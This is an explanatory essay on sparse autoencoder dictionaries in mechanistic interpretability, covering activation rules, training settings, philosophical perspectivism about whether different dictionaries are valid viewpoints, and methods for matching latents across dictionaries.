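# Which training choices give a sparse dictionary its viewpoint on a neural network, and which only make it worse

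## Sparse dictionaries and the settings chosen before training

A sparse dictionary is a learned list of directions, a few of which can be added together to represent a neural network's internal state. The list may have thousands or millions of entries, with perhaps a few dozen or a few hundred active for any one input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, began using these dictionaries because the raw internal state is very hard to read, while many dictionary entries match something a person can name. For example, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found an entry in a dictionary for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

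Before training a sparse dictionary, researchers must choose which part of the network to examine, which text to run through the network, how many entries the dictionary will have, how few of them each input may use, and the rule for counting an entry as active. Changing any of these choices generally produces a different dictionary, which may be another accurate description of the same network or just a worse one.

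### Activation vectors and what neurons respond to

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), and an image model may split a picture into patches. At each place in the network, the computation produces a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each token or patch. A vector of *d* numbers is a point in a *d*-dimensional space, called the activation space. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model that researchers still use in experiments, the main activation vector has 768 numbers per token.

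The obvious way to read such a vector is one number at a time. At some places in a network, each number is the output of a single neuron, and one can look at the inputs that activate that neuron most and see what they share. This sometimes works. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes neurons in the early layers of an image classifier that respond to curves and little else, but adds that neurons this specific seem rare in large language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a more typical neuron, which may respond to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

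Elhage and colleagues propose a possible explanation, the superposition hypothesis. Suppose a network represents each feature, meaning a property of the input, as a direction in activation space. A *d*-dimensional space has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *d*. A network could therefore store far more features than it has dimensions, but they would interfere with one another, since a feature that is present makes features with overlapping directions look slightly present too. If most features are absent from most inputs, this interference is rare and does little harm.

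To see whether training finds this solution, Elhage and colleagues built small networks that had to pass five artificial features through two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the trained network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

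In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) use colours to show how sparsity helps recover features from an activation vector. They represent three colours in a plane, with red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2). Dark red, at one third of full strength, lands on (1/3, 0), and so does salmon, which is full red plus two thirds of green and two thirds of blue. The point alone therefore does not determine the colour. If no colour may mix more than two of the three, the ambiguity disappears, but the scheme can no longer express salmon or white. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also prove that, for suitable directions and randomly chosen features, one can recover which features are present with high probability, as long as the expected number present at once stays within the order of *d*/log *n*, where *n* is the number of features.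 The decomposition of an activation vector thus depends partly on an assumption about how many features can be present at once, which the person who trains the dictionary supplies.

The superposition hypothesis is still open. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis in their broad survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They note that polysemantic neurons can arise even when features do not outnumber neurons, and that dictionary methods can return readable entries even where there is no superposition. A readable dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the network stores its features in superposition.

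### The sparse autoencoder

The usual way to learn a sparse dictionary is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small separate network with a copying task: it takes in an activation vector and has to put out the same vector, with only a few of its internal units active in between. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, slightly adapted, it consists of an encoder and a decoder:

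$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here *x* is the activation vector, a list of *d* numbers. The matrix *W*<sub>enc</sub> has *M* rows, one for each unit of the SAE. These units are called latents, and *M* is the width of the dictionary. Multiplying *x* by one row measures how far *x* points along that latent's encoder direction, and adding the latent's bias from *b*<sub>enc</sub> gives its pre-activation. The activation function σ then sets most of the *M* pre-activations to zero, and the resulting list is *f*(*x*).

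The decoder turns that list back into an activation vector. Each latent owns one column of *W*<sub>dec</sub>, its decoder direction *d<sub>i</sub>*, so the second equation amounts to

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i .$$

A latent at zero adds nothing. The others each add their direction, scaled by their activation. The decoder directions are the dictionary.

Training adjusts both matrices and both biases so as to make a loss small over a large number of activation vectors:

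$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, where *S* measures how much the SAE uses its latents and λ sets the penalty's weight. Ideally, *S* would be the number of active latents, whose average over inputs is the dictionary's L0. But this number changes in jumps, which leaves ordinary training methods no slope to follow, so early SAEs used the L1 penalty, the sum of the activations. L1 is only a rough substitute, because a latent with activation 3 adds three times as much to the penalty as one with activation 1, although each is one active latent. The SAE can also halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction. Many researchers prevent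 this by fixing the length of every decoder direction at one. Templeton and colleagues instead multiply each activation by the length of its decoder direction inside the penalty.

This loss has no term for whether a latent means something or matches a feature that the network uses, so it helps to distinguish a "latent" (what the SAE learned) from a "feature" (what the network supposedly represents). Templeton and colleagues say they have no gold standard for judging a dictionary's quality. They use the training loss as a proxy because, in their experience, low-loss dictionaries tend to have readable latents.

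### Four rules for which latents stay active

SAE designs differ most visibly in σ. Four versions cover most current work.

ReLU, the original choice, keeps every positive pre-activation and sets the negative ones to zero. JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues brought to SAEs, learns a threshold θ for each latent during training. It sets pre-activations below θ to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. TopK keeps the *k* largest pre-activations on each input and sets the rest to zero. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2014) introduced this rule, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied it to language models as large as GPT-4. TopK enforces sparsity directly, so training doesn't need a sparsity penalty. BatchTopK, introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), keeps the *n* × *k*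 largest values across a batch of *n* inputs, so some inputs can have more than *k* active latents and others fewer.

A toy SAE with four latents shows the difference. Input A has pre-activations (3, 1.2, 0.4, −1), and input B has (0.9, 0.8, 0.7, −1).

| Rule | Input A | Input B | Average number active |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (3, 1.2, 0.4, 0) | (0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0) | 3 |
| JumpReLU, θ = 1 | (3, 1.2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
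| TopK, *k* = 1 | (3, 0, 0, 0) | (0.9, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| BatchTopK, *k* = 1, A and B in one batch | (3, 1.2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |

On input A, ReLU is the most lenient rule, JumpReLU is stricter and TopK is the strictest. On input B, JumpReLU is stricter than TopK, leaving no latents active while TopK keeps one. The order changes because JumpReLU compares each pre-activation with a fixed level, and TopK compares it with the others on the same input. When every pre-activation is positive but below the fixed level, JumpReLU activates no latents, but TopK still activates some. The last column shows that three of the four rules have an L0 of exactly 1 over these two inputs. They differ in which latents are active on which input, so a reported L0 does not determine how a dictionary distributes its active latents.

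BatchTopK agrees with JumpReLU here because of what else is in B's batch. If B were paired with an input whose pre-activations are all below 0.8, B would keep both 0.9 and 0.8. An output that depends on the rest of the batch is awkward to interpret, so after training Bussmann and colleagues replace the rule with a fixed threshold, which is the smallest value kept in each batch, averaged over many batches. In the table's batch, the smallest value kept is 1.2.

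If the 0.4 on input A is a false alarm, a ReLU encoder can remove it by lowering its biases by 0.4, but this also reduces the two real activations from 3 and 1.2 to 2.6 and 0.8. JumpReLU uses a threshold to remove the false alarm without changing the other values, which is the argument Rajamanoharan and colleagues make for it.

Implementations also vary in small ways. *Llama Scope* (2024), a published suite of dictionaries for the language model Llama-3.1-8B, applies ReLU before TopK. This changes the output only when fewer than *k* pre-activations are positive. Gao and colleagues do the same in their code and found the training curves indistinguishable with and without the ReLU.

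The table understates the effect of the rule because it applies all four rules to the same pre-activations. In practice, the rule is used throughout training and shapes the learned encoder and decoder, so two SAEs that differ only in σ would normally not have the same four latents.

### The five settings

Someone who sets out to train an SAE meets the choices in roughly this order.

1. Layer and component. Most language models are transformers, in which a running vector for each token, the residual stream, passes through the layers. In each layer an attention block moves information between tokens, an MLP block transforms it token by token, and both add their output to the stream. One can train an SAE on the stream or on either block's output, at any depth. Rajamanoharan and colleagues did all three, after layers 9, 20 and 31 of Google's Gemma 2 9B. Templeton and colleagues took the residual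 stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet; Gao and colleagues took it five sixths of the way through GPT-4.

2. Training data. The SAE learns from the activation vectors that arise while the network reads some body of text. Bussmann and colleagues used a billion tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, in stretches of at most 128 tokens. Gao and colleagues used stretches of 64 tokens, and 40 billion tokens in all for their largest SAE. Templeton and colleagues trained on text only, though their Golden Gate Bridge latent is active on pictures of the bridge as well.

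3. Width. Bussmann and colleagues went from 3,072 to 24,576 latents on GPT-2 small. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, and the largest one by Gao and colleagues has 16 million. A wider dictionary often has several narrow latents where a smaller one has a single broad latent, an effect known as feature splitting. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call the choice of size subjective and recommend trying several.

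4. Sparsity level. With TopK or BatchTopK one simply picks *k*, and Bussmann and colleagues tried 16, 32 and 64. With a penalty one picks λ and finds out the L0 afterwards. Templeton and colleagues set theirs to 5, which left fewer than 300 latents active on an average token. That 5 means nothing outside their own way of scaling the activation vectors, so λ is a poor number to compare across projects, and L0 is the better one.

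5. Activation function. For anyone who downloads a dictionary, this choice often comes bundled with the network. Barez and colleagues note that the Gemma Scope suite uses JumpReLU and the Llama Scope suite TopK. A comparison of Gemma with Llama through these two suites changes the network and the activation function at the same time.

The random seed that sets the initial weights also affects which latents the dictionary learns, though nobody has a reason to prefer one seed to another.

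Suppose two careful people study the same network. One trains a narrow JumpReLU dictionary on web text, and the other trains a wide TopK dictionary on computer code. Both get good reconstructions, but the narrow dictionary has a latent that the other person cannot find in the wide one, and the wide dictionary has hundreds that are missing from the narrow one. Do the two people disagree about the network, or are they describing it from different viewpoints?

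Barez and colleagues support the charitable answer. They advise researchers to present SAE features as "one valid approximate decomposition rather than the true features", since several decompositions may reconstruct the same vectors equally well. But good reconstruction isn't enough to make a dictionary a view of the network. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per input would reconstruct everything perfectly, by having a latent at every point of activation space, yet reveal no structure. The two researchers therefore need another way to tell whether both of their lists are true of the same network or one researcher has only chosen badly.

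## What a setting must do to count as a viewpoint

Calling two dictionaries different views of one network uses a metaphor from eyesight. Philosophers of science have used the same metaphor since the 2000s, under the name perspectivism, to explain how scientists can describe one thing in different ways and more than one description can be right. They disagree about what a perspective is, and a training setting counts as one under only some of their definitions.

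### Instruments, pictures and communities

Ronald Giere, whose book *Scientific Perspectivism* (2006) started the current debate, began with colour vision. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science*, he argued that what someone sees depends partly on the world and partly on their visual system. Human and bee eyes respond to different ranges of wavelengths, so a person and a bee get different images of the same flower. Both images are of a real flower, and neither is the only correct one.

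Giere extended this to scientific instruments, which also respond only to some inputs. In brain imaging, one of his examples, a CAT scan uses X-rays to show the brain's structure, and a PET scan uses gamma rays to show which parts are active. Which one to use depends on what one wants to know. Metapsychology's *Scientific Perspectivism*, a review of the book, adds that even within its range, an instrument can't detect every difference between inputs. The review also describes the many choices that go into an astronomical picture, such as a Hubble photograph that took infrared detectors, four filters and 13 hours of exposure.

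An SAE fits this description quite well, because it responds to some patterns in the activation vectors and ignores others, and its settings affect which patterns it responds to. Changing the width or the activation function is then a bit like changing the filter on a telescope. But it is also a bit like putting the telescope out of focus, since an unfocused telescope responds selectively too. Giere's account gives little reason to exclude the unfocused telescope other than the user's purpose. He holds that a model need only resemble its target in the respects its users care about, and only as closely as their purposes require.

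In *Science as Representation* (2004), Bas van Fraassen treats a perspective drawing as a kind of measurement. The drawing depends on a point in space, an orientation and a plane onto which the artist projects the scene, and it records how things look "from here". He names two marks of a perspectival picture: occlusion, where a near object hides a far one, and marginal distortion, where shapes stretch towards the edges. Elgin's *Keeping things in perspective* (2010), an essay on van Fraassen's later book *Scientific Representation* (2008), discusses a third mark, explicit non-commitment. A picture of a man in a hat leaves open whether he is bald, because drawing the hat rules out drawing what is under it. A stick figure also leaves open the man's girth, but only because the artist did not address it.

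A dictionary can fail to show a feature for two reasons. One is that the training setting suppresses its latent. On input A of the toy SAE, TopK with *k* = 1 sets the second latent to zero only because the first is larger. The other is that the SAE never learned a latent for the feature. In either case, someone who reads "no active latent" as "the feature is absent" could be wrong.

Van Fraassen does not count every change of description as a change of perspective. Copernicus put the sun at rest and Tycho Brahe put the earth at rest, so positions and speeds differ between their models. But nothing in either model hides anything else, and one can convert each model into the other. Van Fraassen calls it natural but inaccurate to describe such frames of reference as perspectival. Rotating the axes of GPT-2 small's activation space would likewise change all 768 numbers without losing information.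 An SAE does lose information, because its active latents rebuild the activation vector only approximately. This makes it closer to a drawing than to a set of axes, and there's no reason to expect an exact way to calculate one dictionary's latents from another's.

Michela Massimi defines a perspective much more broadly, as the actual "scientific practice of a real scientific community" at a given time (quoted in *Perspectival Realism*, a review of her 2022 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). That practice includes the community's claims, its tools for making them, and its principles for deciding whether the tools are reliable. The width of a dictionary is a setting on one tool. Massimi also warns against calling each model in a practice a separate perspective on its target. On her definition, someone using a narrow JumpReLU dictionary and someone using a wide TopK dictionary share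 a perspective. If anything in this area qualifies as a perspective, it is mechanistic interpretability as a whole.

Part of Massimi's view does apply to single settings. She holds that the truth of a claim depends on how the world is, while the way a community justifies the claim varies between perspectives. So nobody can defend a false statement about a network by saying it is true from the viewpoint of a dictionary with 16,384 latents.

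No published work seems to treat SAE features as perspectives in any of these senses. The closest is *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), where Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues argue that a network may have several good decompositions, though they call this pluralism. In *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, Culcu (2025) sorted five machine-learning papers by their unstated philosophy and found that three treat learned structures as useful constructions and none treats them as existing independently in nature. But only one person did the sorting, and none of the five papers is about SAEs.

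Applying perspectivism to SAE settings means reasoning by analogy from telescopes, brain scanners and paintings. The analogy is weakest on calibration. Astronomers can test a new telescope on a star that others have already measured, but there is no known list of a large language model's features to test a new SAE against.

### Five tests

None of these philosophers proposes the five tests below as a set. Each test takes an idea from at least one of them, but the comparison between seeds and the condition of equal cost are additions for dictionaries.

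The most basic test, *same target*, requires both dictionaries to describe the same activation vectors, taken from the same place in the same network on the same inputs. Giere's chapter *Color Vision* pairs the compatibility of visual perspectives with the uniqueness of the world, which he treats as a matter of method. Van Fraassen similarly says that all the views of a room must fit together well enough to count as views "of" that room. The dictionaries need not have been trained on the vectors they describe. An SAE trained on web pages and one trained on computer code can both process the same page of text, and one can then compare what they show.

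A difference between dictionaries should also be *repeatable*, meaning larger than the difference between two training runs that vary only in their seed. If doubling the width replaces a third of the latents, but changing the seed also replaces a third, there is no evidence yet that the width affected those latents. This test draws on Giere's point about finite discrimination, since an instrument cannot support distinctions finer than its own noise. It also draws on Massimi, who makes the reliability of a community's claims central to her account.

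The claims that people make from a dictionary are *accurate* only if they pass checks other than the training loss. Massimi's separation of truth from justification supports this, as does Elgin's example of a metallurgist who looks for metal fatigue by running several kinds of test and checking the results against each other. The training loss cannot settle whether a latent stands for bridges, or whether the network uses that latent. To test the first claim, people can check whether the latent is active on new sentences about bridges and inactive on sentences about rivers without bridges. To test the second, they can change the latent's activation and watch the output.

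Two dictionaries are *translatable* when a known relation explains why each shows what it does. The idea comes from van Fraassen, who notes that Copernicus and Tycho could each describe the other's model as showing how things look from a different vantage point. Dictionaries need only a looser relation, like the one between drawings of the same scene. If a barn hides a horse in one drawing, we cannot work out the horse's shape from that drawing, but we can explain why the horse is missing.

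An example from Elgin shows why it matters. University-wide admissions figures at Berkeley once suggested discrimination against women, while the figures for each department indicated the contrary. Some invented numbers show how both can be right:

| | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Department X | 48 of 80 (60%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Department Y | 4 of 20 (20%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |
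| Both together | 52 of 100 (52%) | 33 of 100 (33%) |

Women do better than men in each department but worse overall, because most of them applied to the department that rejects most people. That explanation makes the two sets of figures compatible views of the same applicants, when they would otherwise look contradictory. Elgin adds that it is a mistake to use the coarse figures for a question that needs the fine ones, even though every coarse figure is correct.

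When two dictionaries conflict and nobody can explain how they are related, it is better to call this an unresolved disagreement than a difference of viewpoint. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar objection by Morrison about models of the atomic nucleus, which she thinks contradict one another too deeply to be just descriptions of different aspects of it.

Finally, a dictionary should be *undominated*. Dictionary B dominates dictionary A if B needs no more resources, does at least as well for every stated purpose, and does better for at least one. Without the last condition, two equally good dictionaries would dominate each other. The idea that purposes matter comes from Giere and van Fraassen. Van Fraassen holds that whether a representation is adequate depends on its purpose, and that it may have to distort things to serve that purpose.

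Suppose three dictionaries use equal resources and are compared on two jobs, detecting a topic and steering the model's output. Out of 100, A scores 90 and 60, B scores 70 and 80, and C scores 70 and 60. A is best at detection and B at steering. Both dominate C, because each matches it at one job and beats it at the other. C would count as a viewpoint if someone added a third job at which it did best. The jobs therefore have to be stated before the comparison, or a determined author could find one to justify almost any dictionary. The resource being held equal also has to be specified, since it could be computing power, memory or the number of active latents that a person has to read.

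### Two telescopes and a bad focus

Suppose an astronomer photographs one patch of sky with three telescopes of the same size and price. Two are in sharp focus, one recording visible light and the other infrared. The third records visible light but is out of focus, so every star becomes a small disc.

All three have the same target and give repeatable results. On every clear night, the infrared picture shows stars that are missing from the sharp visible one, and the blurred picture shows discs. Repeating the observation rules out chance effects such as a passing cloud, but it can't reveal a fault that is there every time.

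Accuracy depends on what the astronomer claims, so a poor instrument can pass the accuracy test if its user claims very little. From the infrared picture she may conclude that there is a star behind a dark cloud, and a radio telescope might confirm it. From the blurred picture she may conclude that two neighbouring stars are one wide object, and the sharp picture shows that she is wrong. But if she knows the focus is bad, she can claim only that there is a source of light somewhere within the disc, which is true.

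Translation works surprisingly well for the blurred picture, because we can calculate almost all of it from the sharp one by spreading out each point of light. Nobody could calculate the infrared picture from the visible one, even though we can explain why some stars appear in only one of these two sharp pictures, which is that dust blocks visible light more than infrared.

The blurred telescope fails the last test for the same reason. If the astronomer can produce the blurred picture from the sharp one, the sharp telescope can do everything the blurred one does, and more. But it can't replace the infrared telescope, which shows what is behind the dust.

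Astronomers sometimes defocus a telescope on purpose when they measure the brightness of a very bright star, because concentrated light would overload the detector. A sharp picture would therefore lose information too, so the blurred one is better for measuring brightness. Whether bad focus is an error depends on the set of purposes the pictures must serve, though for most sets it clearly is one.

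Such a one-way relation is a warning sign with dictionaries too. If one dictionary's latents can be derived from another's, but not the other way round, the first dictionary should be useful in some way the second is not, perhaps because it is quicker to read.

### One true set of features

A realist would find this too lenient. In the realist's view, the network has its own set of features, and a dictionary is good to the extent that it matches them. Settings that improve the match are better, and anyone who calls the other settings viewpoints is only making excuses for them.

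This standard is clearly right for the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. The researchers put in five features and know what they are, so a dictionary with only four of them has missed one.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that real networks also have something definite to match. A network that does well on new data must have picked up regularities from its training data. Regularities make compression possible, just as an equation and starting conditions can replace a long list of an idealised pendulum's positions. A network that generalises therefore contains learned structure. They call the ideal account of how the network uses this structure to turn inputs into outputs its "ur-explanation", and argue that each network has only one. A researcher's explanation is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent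 that the intermediate activations it gives at each layer match the network's own. Giving the right outputs isn't enough, because a different algorithm could give the same ones.

*Scientific perspectivism* (Massimi, 2012) discusses another realist argument, the philosopher Anjan Chakravartty's objection to Giere that a selective detector does not make the facts it detects perspectival. Charged bodies exert forces on one another whichever instrument one uses. Similarly, if a network represents the language of a text along some direction, a dictionary that lacks this direction has missed it. This objection seems right, and it is compatible with the five tests, since a claim about the network has to be accurate whatever the viewpoint. It is still disputed whether the facts about a network add up to one complete list of features that a dictionary could match.

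Lewis Smith, who works on language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, accepts that networks represent many things as directions in activation space. But he doubts what he calls the strong feature hypothesis, which says that networks represent everything this way and that each direction stands for one thing a person can understand. If the hypothesis were true, a long enough list of features would describe a network's whole computation.

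One of his arguments is that the world does not come divided into simple concepts. It is unclear whether a network should have a feature for dogs, one for greyhounds, or both. He also gives the example of a network that represents a red triangle by adding a direction for red to a direction for triangles, and does the same for all combinations of three colours and three shapes. Six directions are enough to describe this, but an SAE with more latents could instead learn nine, one for each combination.

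The usual training loss would be lower for the dictionary of nine. Suppose the six directions are orthogonal and have length one. The dictionary of six reconstructs a red triangle with two latents, each with an activation of 1, so its L0 and L1 penalty on this input are both 2. The dictionary of nine needs only one latent. Its decoder direction also has length one, so its activation must be √2, or about 1.41. Both measures of sparsity are therefore lower, and the reconstruction is still perfect.

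Smith's other main argument, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can have knowledge without representing it explicitly. A chess program may choose one move over another because of a very deep search through possible continuations, and there may be no single part of the program that represents the reason for the choice. A dictionary could not list such knowledge however wide it was. There may also be directions that have a clear function inside the computation but no counterpart in the input, like the counter in a program's loop, and these would be hard to recognise from the texts that activate them.

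Smith wrote in the discussion of his essay that if a single true set of features existed, a wide enough or well enough tuned SAE should converge on it. He knew of no evidence that this happens, even in toy models. In a later review of the essay, he wrote that he should have been more confident that the strong hypothesis is wrong. He still thinks SAEs are useful for exploring a network approximately.

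His arguments count more against the idea of a complete list than against Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who explicitly avoid committing to the SAE's picture of features. A network could have a unique ur-explanation that no list of directions captures, but realism would then be less help in choosing between dictionaries. The dictionaries of six and nine both reproduce the activations perfectly, so comparing activations at that layer cannot distinguish them. To prefer the six, one would need to know that the network handles colour and shape separately, for example because a later layer responds to red regardless of shape. Researchers can test this by intervening on the network, but the result would already count under the accuracy test.

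The realist standard may well be right as an ideal. Its drawback for choosing settings for a large language model is that nobody can yet measure how far a dictionary is from the true set, if there is one.

### Usefulness alone

A pragmatist would drop the true set and keep whichever dictionary works. Williams and colleagues come close to this view, pointing out that biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the correct one. A neuron's firing is a simple event in one explanation and the result of ion channels opening and closing in another. Which level matters most depends largely on the researcher's goals.

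They therefore reject the "One True Decomposition" and propose to judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. If there is no single correct level of detail, feature splitting in wider dictionaries is roughly what one should expect, since different widths give different levels. Researchers often treat splitting as a problem because it leaves them without a principled way to choose between levels.

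The main attraction of this standard is that researchers can apply it today. An experiment can test whether a latent detects spam, or whether changing it alters the model's tone. The common advice to choose the width according to the task also follows directly from this standard.

But usefulness alone is too weak a standard for claims about a network. Suppose a latent separates honest from deceptive answers in a test set only because the deceptive answers are longer. It would stop being useful when deceptive answers were short. Williams and colleagues also ask for causal understanding and for success across different research contexts, and a latent that tracks length would fail on both counts. These additions make their standard much like the accuracy test.

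Pragmatism still doesn't require two useful dictionaries to agree. If one dictionary has a single latent for legal and medical advice and another has two, a pragmatist can use both without asking how they are related. That is fine for someone who wants a working detector, but someone judging a claim about how the network represents advice needs to know whether the dictionaries agree, which is why the five tests include translation.

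The standards would sort the settings as follows. The last column says what the five tests leave to the evidence.

| Setting | Realist | Pragmatist | Five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and component | Each place has its own true set, so a change of place is a change of subject | Use the place where the task goes best | Doubtful from the start, because the vectors differ |
| Training data | Text that lacks a true feature gives an incomplete dictionary | Use text that resembles the task | A viewpoint if both dictionaries support accurate claims about the same vectors |
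| Width | The right width is the number of true features | Choose by task | A viewpoint if one can relate broad latents to narrow ones and each width is best for something |
| Sparsity level | There is a correct L0, the number of features actually present | Choose by task | A viewpoint if several levels are accurate and none dominates |
| Activation function | The best rule is the one that recovers the true features | Use whatever performs well and cheaply | Depends mostly on whether one rule dominates |
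| Seed | Differences between seeds are errors | Keep the run that works best | Never a viewpoint, because it sets the noise level for the other comparisons |

The standards can disagree about the coloured shapes. If the network handles colour and shape separately, a realist counts the dictionary of six as correct and the dictionary of nine as a mistake. A pragmatist who only has to find red triangles may prefer the nine, since a single latent identifies them. The five tests can accept both dictionaries, because both describe the same vectors, each of the nine latents is the sum of one colour and one shape, and each dictionary is better for some purpose. The six, for example, can also describe a combination that never appeared in training. But this acceptance covers only accurate claims, so it would be wrong from any viewpoint to use the nine latents to argue that the network has no separate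 representation of red.

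## Comparing two dictionaries, and the differences that chance produces

The dictionaries of six and nine were easy to compare, because "red triangle" obviously combines "red" and "triangle". Two dictionaries for a language model may each have tens of thousands of latents, in no particular order. Shuffling an SAE's latents doesn't change what it computes, as long as each encoder row moves together with its decoder column. So before counting what two dictionaries have in common, we have to decide which latent in one corresponds to which latent in the other.

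### Matching latents by direction

The usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity. For two decoder directions *d* and *e*, both of length one, it is

$$\cos(d, e) = \sum_{n} d_n e_n ,$$

which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In a space of 768 dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1. Even the closest of 32,768 random directions would typically reach only about 0.15. A cosine of 0.7 is therefore very unlikely to come from luck, though it is looser than it sounds, since it allows an angle of about 46 degrees.

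The quickest way to match dictionaries A and B is to take each latent in A and find the latent in B with the highest cosine. Several latents in A can then end up with the same partner. The Hungarian algorithm prevents this by giving every latent a different partner, and it picks the pairing with the highest total cosine. Suppose each dictionary has two latents, with these cosines:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
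| A1 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

Matching by highest cosine pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, so it doesn't show that B2 has no close counterpart. The Hungarian algorithm maximizes the total cosine, so it pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 (0.60 + 0.90) rather than A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 (0.95 + 0.20), even though A1 is almost identical to B1.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use the Hungarian algorithm to match the latents of two SAEs twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They count a latent as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7, and they call the rest orphans. In the pair of SAEs they examined most closely, the average cosine was 0.72 where the two matchings agreed and 0.33 where they disagreed, so agreement between the matchings is a fairly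 good sign of a real match.

For dictionaries of equal width, the choice between the two algorithms hardly matters. Paulo and Belrose got essentially the same fraction of shared latents with either. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the sets matched by the two algorithms overlapped by 97.8%. The other parts of the matching rule can matter more. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three different numbers for the same pair of dictionaries, all of which can be described as "overlap": the mean highest cosine, the fraction of latents above 0.7, and a stricter fraction that also requires the encoders to match.

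One-to-one matching becomes misleading when the dictionaries have different widths. If one has 16,384 latents and the other has 65,536, the algorithm can match at most 16,384 latents in the larger dictionary, so at least 75% of the larger dictionary's latents stay unmatched. This would be true even if every latent in the larger dictionary were a near copy of one in the smaller, so the unmatched share doesn't show that three quarters of the larger dictionary is new.

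Highest cosine similarity avoids this limit if one reports both how many narrow latents have a close counterpart in the wide dictionary and how many wide latents have one in the narrow dictionary. The wide dictionary offers more chances of a lucky match, but for random directions in 768 dimensions this only raises the expected best cosine from about 0.14 to 0.16. Leask and colleagues use another method, stitching, in which they move latents from one dictionary into the other and observe how the reconstruction changes.

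A strict threshold gives some protection against chance matches, but an average cosine gives none unless the average for random directions is known. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* therefore compares every score with the score of random dictionaries. In experiments with limited computing power, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between decoders was still within 1.5% of the random level. Two SAEs can thus reconstruct activations about equally well even when their decoders are about as similar as random ones.

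### Direction, activity and effect

All of these methods compare the directions of latents. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) also compare when latents are active and how they affect the network's output. They prove that the three comparisons can disagree.

In one of their constructions, two latents have the same decoder direction, but one is active only when a quantity is small and the other only when it is large. The decoder cosine between them is 1, yet they are never active together. In another, two latents have decoder directions at right angles but are always active together with equal strength. Two latents can also point in nearly the same direction and have opposite effects, if the later layers respond only to the small part in which the directions differ.

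To compare whole dictionaries, Suvorikova and colleagues drop the requirement that each latent have one partner. They give each latent a weight, its "energy", which is the average of its squared activation, and scale the weights in each dictionary to add up to one. The similarity of latent *j* in one dictionary and latent *k* in the other is

$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{\sum_t h_j(t)\,h_k(t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t h_j(t)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t h_k(t)^2}} ,$$

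where *h<sub>j</sub>*(*t*) is the activation of latent *j* on token *t*, and the sums run over all the tokens in the text. Moving energy from *j* to *k* costs 2(1 − ρ<sub>jk</sub>) per unit. The method then looks for the cheapest way to redistribute the energy of the first dictionary so that it matches the second, an approach known as optimal transport. (A small extra term spreads the energy slightly, which makes the solution unique.) The total cost measures how different the dictionaries are, and the individual transfers show where the difference lies.

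Suppose a narrow dictionary has one latent for animals with 10% of the energy. A wider one has a latent for pets with 7% and a latent for wild animals with 3%. These two are never active at the same time, and together they reproduce the animal latent exactly. If we consider only these three latents, optimal transport sends 70% of the animal latent's energy to pets and 30% to wild animals. One-to-one matching would pair the animal latent with only one of the two and leave the other unmatched.

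In a real example from a tiny language model trained on children's stories, two latents from different seeds both responded to words like "mom" and "dad". On stories about families, 98.75% of the first latent's energy went to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second latent's energy. The second therefore covers nearly everything the first does and much else, which a yes-or-no match would not show.

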